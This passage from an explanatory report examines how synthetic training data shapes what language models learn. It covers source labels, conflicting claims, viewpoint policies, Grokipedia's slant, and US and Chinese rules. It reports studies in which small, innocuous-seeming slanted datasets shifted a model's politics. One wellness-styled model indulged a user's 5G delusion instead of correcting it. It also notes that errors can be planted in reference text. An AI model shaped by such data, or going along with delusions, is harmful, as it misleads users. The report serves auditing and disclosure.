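The addresses could also steer the model's answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. It had evidently learned that the two sites contain different kinds of text.

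More surprisingly, replacing every address with a random string worked just as well for training. Marking which documents came from the same place was enough, without any information about Wikipedia's reputation. This fits the experiment with GOOD and BAD, where the model learned how reliable each meaningless tag was from the statements that followed it. Gao and colleagues also describe earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), which found that adding a special token in front of biographies helped a model remember the facts in them when the rest of the training text was unrelated.

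The labels' level of detail seems to matter. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses, quality scores and topic labels, and reported that adding addresses made models learn to predict text faster. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores could also help if they were precise enough. With finely graded scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. With only three grades, the labels made no noticeable difference. The scores measured how educational a page was, not whether it was accurate, so a well-written page with wrong dates could still score highly.

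Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial languages with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. This could be a real problem for factual questions, many of which are short.

None of these experiments with labels tested whether a model rejects a false claim because it came from a bad source. Testing this would require training a model on conflicting claims from labeled sources, then asking it closed-book questions without the labels.

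### Consequences for people who make training data

Adding "according to Encyclopaedia Britannica" to a generated example probably won't make a model more likely to accept the claim, and attributing a doubtful claim to an anonymous forum probably won't prevent the model from learning it. Developers can control what a model learns more reliably by changing the number of examples. If they want to include a weak source for its coverage, it makes sense to generate fewer examples from it and leave out claims that no other source supports.

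The examples should also agree with one another. If some give 1931 as the year the Skerrow lamp stopped burning oil and others give 1913, better-looking citations won't resolve the conflict. A developer can find such conflicts before training by grouping the generated claims by subject and comparing them. This won't catch a mistake that every example repeats, whether a generating model made it by accident or someone planted it in the reference text, so the most repeated claims need the most careful checks against an independent source.

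Replacing an old belief may take more text than usual pipelines provide. Slocum and colleagues needed 1 to 5 million tokens for a single claim, usually one that contradicted what the model had already learned, while Lin and colleagues generated about 170,000 tokens for a whole Wikipedia article. The methods and models differ too much for an exact comparison, and other text may support a true correction. Still, a developer who updates one sentence in an article and generates the usual number of examples shouldn't assume that the new version has replaced the old one in the model. Asking about the consequences of the change, and having a simulated user disagree for a few rounds, would test this better than asking for the new fact directly.

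## Curation decisions on disputed questions, omissions and viewpoint

A training set can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose five trials have tested a sleep remedy, which added 12 minutes of sleep in one trial and made no difference in the other four. If a developer generates a hundred examples from a report on the successful trial and none from the others, the trained model will probably recommend the remedy. An entailment checker would pass all hundred examples because each one agrees with its source passage.

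### True sentences that mislead

Bill Adair, the journalist who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's article about his career. But he writes in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) that the article highlights trivial events, underplays larger ones and includes no criticism. Training examples generated from the article would repeat those choices even if they were perfectly grounded in it.

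Developers also decide how much space each subject gets, sometimes without meaning to. SYNTH has 100 questions per passage, and it includes every section of the 10,000 top-ranked Wikipedia articles but only the opening of articles ranked just below them. A top-ranked article with 15 sections therefore produces 1,500 questions, while one that just missed that group produces 100. *It's All Training* treats this as weighting subjects by importance. That is reasonable, but it means the volunteers who rank Wikipedia's articles also decide how much a model learns about each one.

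Word choice can also change the viewpoint a text appears to hold. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity in the embryo. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compare how Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model, report the signing. The sentences are very similar, except that Grokipedia's begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

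The sentences differ less than one would expect from those numbers. Both use the supporters' name for the law, the "Heartbeat Bill", although only Wikipedia puts it in quotation marks. Grokipedia adds that the ban typically applies from about six weeks of pregnancy, which many readers would want to know. A generating model that copied either sentence would pass on its wording along with the fact.

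### One question, three training examples

A developer also has to decide whether an example asserts a view or attributes it to someone. Take the question "Do increases in the minimum wage cost jobs?" One possible training answer asserts one side:

> Yes. When a government raises the price of labor, employers buy less of it. They cut hours, hire fewer beginners and automate.

Some employers do all of these things, but training on the answer would teach a model to state a disputed general claim as fact and to omit studies that found small effects or none.

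Another answer attributes both sides:

> Opponents argue that employers respond by hiring fewer people. Supporters argue that better-paid workers stay longer and spend more, so few jobs disappear.

Training examples that only report each side's position teach the model who holds which view and why, but nothing about the evidence. Such examples are hard to fault, but a model that overgeneralizes from them might also treat settled questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, in the same way.

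A third answer gives the evidence and says how uncertain it is:

> It depends mainly on the size of the increase. Many studies of modest increases have found little or no change in total employment, though some have found losses among teenagers and other low-paid workers. There is less evidence about large increases, and the risk is probably greater where wages are low. Whether higher pay for most workers would justify some lost jobs is a question of values, which these studies can't settle.

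This is the most useful of the three answers and the hardest to generate. Words such as "many" and "probably" summarize a whole body of research, so a generating model can't choose them properly from one passage. It needs a recent review article or several conflicting studies. The answer will also go out of date as economists publish more.

### Policies for different kinds of question

The right approach to a disputed question depends on what kind of question it is. Whether vaccines cause autism is a settled factual question (they don't). How a large minimum-wage increase affects employment is an open empirical question, which better evidence could settle. How much inequality a society should accept is a question of values. Many political arguments mix all three kinds of question, so it helps to separate them before writing examples.

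Misjudging whether a question is settled can do harm. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia's entry on vaccines and autism gave prominence to discredited researchers whose papers had been retracted, which made a settled question look open. The opposite mistake, presenting an open question as settled, can lead a model to dismiss people who may turn out to be right.

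A developer who follows expert consensus relies on people who have read far more of the evidence than most curators. This approach is hard to improve on for settled facts, but the consensus can be wrong. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a model trained on that consensus would have contradicted the researchers who showed that bacteria cause most of them. Experts also have no special authority on values. An economist can estimate how many jobs a policy would eliminate, but that expertise doesn't settle whether the benefits are worth the loss.

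Wikipedia represents views according to their standing in reliable sources. A curator who does the same doesn't have to decide who is right, and anyone can check the summary against the sources. People can still dispute which sources count as reliable. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, cite research that traces some of Wikipedia's bias to its editors, who are disproportionately young, white, Western and male, and to the sources they use, whose authors often come from the same groups.

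Some developers prefer to stay neutral. People of every political view may use the same model, and they didn't choose its opinions, which is a strong argument for neutrality on questions of values. But on settled facts, neutrality produces false balance. Neutrality is also hard to measure. Vlahos and colleagues gave four models the same articles and the same eight-part definition of neutrality, based on Wikipedia's. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25%.

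Developers can also let users choose the viewpoint, for instance by training a model to give a socialist or a conservative assessment of a budget on request. This respects differences in values, and the user knows which one the answer reflects. But a user could also ask the model to confirm that vaccines cause autism, and the model still needs a default for people who don't express a preference.

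These policies work best in combination. It makes sense to follow expert consensus on settled facts, give the evidence and its limits on open questions, and attribute views on questions of values, where users can reasonably ask for a particular perspective. The developer still has to decide which questions belong in which group, and people will dispute some of those decisions.

### Slant in Wikipedia

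Research has mostly found Wikipedia's political slant to be modest. Reviewing earlier work, Vlahos and colleagues describe the encyclopedia as largely neutral overall but less so in political articles. One study found a mild to moderate tendency to describe right-of-center public figures more negatively than left-of-center ones. Other research cited by Koch and Posztos found less bias in articles that editors had revised more often. Rarely edited articles may therefore be more biased as well as less accurate.

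Vlahos and colleagues also collected articles about 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. They asked Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek to rate each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favor. The models rated 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased, more often for the person than against. Wikipedia tended to favor socially liberal politicians. The politicians' ideology scores came from experts' assessments of their parties, so the models didn't decide who counted as liberal. But most leading models lean somewhat left, so they may have missed some of the bias in that direction.

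Cultural slant comes mainly from which subjects a curator includes. About 20% of SYNTH is in languages other than English, but English articles determined what it covers. Its reasoning traces are in English even when the question is not. *It's All Training* acknowledges that SYNTH's makers deliberately selected knowledge relevant to Wikipedia's English-speaking contributors. It adds that this knowledge closely matches what standard benchmarks test, so those benchmarks would hardly reveal what is missing. A model trained this way might discuss the US Senate in fluent French but know little about a French regional council. *It's All Training* recommends adding texts originally written in other languages. Since each Wikipedia edition has its own volunteers, this would bring in other viewpoints as well as other subjects.

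### How a slant spreads beyond its subject

A one-sided set of examples can change a model's answers on subjects that the examples never mention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. The answers were in dry academic prose and didn't mention parties or politicians. The researchers reviewed them by hand to make sure they were factually defensible and kept to economics.

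They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). They repeated the experiment with more practical datasets, including business advice and guidance for human resources departments that emphasized systemic causes of workplace problems. The table shows the average change from the original model across ten ideological categories.

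| Training data | Examples | Average shift (positive is left) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Human resources guidance | 50 | +0.152 |

The business questions covered topics like pricing and revenue forecasts. A company could easily fine-tune a model on such data without any political aim.

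Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-leaning associations. GPT-4.1 may also have started left of center, in which case the balanced answers moved it toward the middle. Without an agreed center, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models also gave more extreme answers to leading questions. On a set of prompts meant to elicit hard-left views, the extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.37 after training on left-leaning economics and to 0.31 after training on right-leaning economics. Part of the increase may therefore be a greater willingness to say extreme things of any kind.

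Two other datasets bear more directly on truthfulness, and checking facts alone would not have found a problem with either. One consisted of 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for dietary supplements. Every claim had research support and every dose was within the studied range, but the text emphasized whatever would sell the product. The other contained accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the style of a wellness magazine without changing their content. The researchers then tested how firmly the models corrected users who described dangerous delusions. The original model scored 0.74 out of 1, the supplement model 0.59 and the wellness-magazine model 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, for example, the wellness-magazine model offered sympathy instead of correcting the misconception, as the original had.

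Graham and colleagues suggest that a model infers what sort of person would write its training examples and then answers as that person would. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained a model to use outdated bird names, it answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The names had been correct in their day, so a developer who generates examples from old, out-of-copyright textbooks could cause the same problem even if the examples contain nothing that was false when the books appeared. Putting the date in each example and mixing in plenty of modern text may help, though this needs testing.

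Mixing in other data reduced the political effect but didn't remove it. When Graham and colleagues combined the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and the right-leaning model kept less. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, at +0.09 and −0.04. All of these datasets were small and consistently slanted, whereas an encyclopedia combines the work of many authors whose differing slants may partly cancel out. That is less likely if a single model writes all of it.

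### xAI's plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed doing this on a much larger scale. According to Business Today (2025), he wanted xAI's Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk had complained that other AI models suffered from an ideological "mind virus". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that he also asked users of X for "divisive facts" to use in the training, by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements.

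Removing errors from training text is a reasonable goal, and Wikipedia has plenty of them. But if Grok decides what counts as an error, no reference text can correct its confident mistakes, and it could delete true statements unnoticed. The request for divisive facts has a similar weakness, because even if every statement were true, a collection chosen for being divisive would give a distorted picture of most subjects. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that its influence could spread to other subjects.

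Grokipedia, which xAI launched on October 27, 2025, lets outsiders see how Grok rewrites a reference work. Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", presented Grokipedia as a more complete and balanced alternative. He said Grok had worked through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, adding, changing and deleting material. None of the comparisons described here examined whether xAI trains its models on Grokipedia.

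*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Grokipedia and Wikipedia at Grokipedia's launch. Many Grokipedia articles carried the open license that Wikipedia uses, and these were on average 90% similar to their Wikipedia counterparts. The others were 77% similar. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share of those sources were reliable. Part of this comparison relied on ratings by Wikipedia's editors, which favors Wikipedia. That bias is a weaker explanation for Grokipedia's 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, though these are a tiny share of the total.

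All four judges used by Vlahos and colleagues, including Grok, found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. They rated 39% of its articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia was particularly favorable to politicians on the economic right and less favorable to social liberals. Because the definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia, the researchers repeated the test without that definition on 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

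Koch and Posztos compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in November 2026. They had a classifier estimate how conservative or liberal the author of each sentence seemed, and called the difference between these two probabilities the text's lean. For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, they also had an ideology score calculated from those votes, which runs from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). On average, the difference between the two encyclopedias followed this formula:

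Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

Grokipedia's biography leaned 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's for a conservative with a score of 0.5, and about 0.05 further left for a liberal with a score of −0.5. The two encyclopedias lean equally at a score of about −0.3, close to a typical Democrat's, which is why the lean of Democrats' biographies hardly differed on average. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no clear extra shift, though the comparison covered only 58 candidates.

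Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates political differences rather than simply favoring one party. They suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This is hard to reconcile with Vlahos and colleagues' finding that Grokipedia is less favorable to social liberals. The two studies covered different politicians and used different measures, and Koch and Posztos' classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's positions. An article that says more about a senator's liberal positions could score as more liberal without being more favorable to the senator. But differences in length don't explain Koch and Posztos' result, because it also held for the pairs of articles closest in length.

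Grokipedia had grown to more than 6 million articles by August 2026, but DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any of them had changed since April 24. More than 13,000 suggested edits were waiting for a decision. Other AI systems were also citing Grokipedia, about 356,000 times in a March count, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia.

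According to Adair, updates resumed in late September, but Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about Adair still contained 32 errors. Only seven were details Grok seemed to have made up. A second article combined Adair's career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Even so, Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's ability to find obscure details and add context and balance that Wikipedia's articles often lack.

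### What governments require

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two requirements for language models that US agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which means models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means they must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

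The truth-seeking requirement resembles the minimum-wage answer that gives the evidence and its limits. The neutrality requirement is harder to apply because officials have to decide what counts as dogma. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It wouldn't cover a company that fine-tuned a model on human resources advice without realizing the advice was slanted.

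In December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required them to put both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The instructions expire after two years unless the budget office extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance in May. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the principles there too. On October 20, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials model contract language and told them compliance was mandatory.

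The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, has softened its draft contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, mandatory since October 19, 2026, drops the list of principles and most references to them. It requires "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks officials could still use the clause to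 pressure vendors, though less easily than under the draft.

China regulates the content that models produce for the public as well as what the government buys. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power or national unity. The measures also require developers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A developer can avoid open conflict between these requirements by leaving a sensitive subject out of the data. Every remaining sentence could then be true, but the trained model would still give a seriously incomplete account of the country's history.

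### What developers would have to disclose

To inspect choices like these, outsiders would need more than a general description of the training process. The most useful documents would be:

- a list of the reference texts, with their dates and the number of examples from each
- the instructions to the generating model, including any rules for disputed subjects
- a sample of what the filters removed
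- a random sample of finished examples, each linked to its source passage
- test results on political and cultural questions that the training data doesn't cover

Reporting the number of examples per text would show differences in weight, such as the gap between 1,500 and 100 questions in SYNTH. Releasing a sample of removed material would help outsiders find omissions, which they can't see by reading the finished data.

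US agencies get much less than this. Vought's instructions require them to request a model card, system card or data card, which are developers' summaries of their products. He notes that vendors rarely produce all three. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests and for details of any changes a developer made to comply with another government's rules, which could reveal adjustments for Chinese law. However, Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data. Agencies should still review free open-source models, but they don't have to apply the requirements to them.

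*It's All Training* reports that none of the synthetic datasets frontier labs have built for their own models is public. Pleias discloses far more, including the SYNTH dataset and the proportions of different kinds of question, though not the generating code. Graham and colleagues released their training data and test prompts but withheld the trained models to limit misuse.

Records of later changes also matter if they are accurate. Anyone can look up who changed a Wikipedia article, when, and what other editors said about it. Grokipedia has a public log of suggested edits, but DiResta and Robertson found that after a mass rewrite in March 2026, the log listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, even though some of the changes still appeared in the articles.

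Even a small sample of training examples would let outsiders run a useful test. Graham and colleagues put five examples from a dataset into GPT-4.1's prompt, without training the model on them, and asked about unrelated subjects. The answers usually shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but less far. The test missed some of the changes from fine-tuning, so finding no shift wouldn't prove that a dataset is harmless. A clear shift would be a reason to examine the dataset more closely before training on it.
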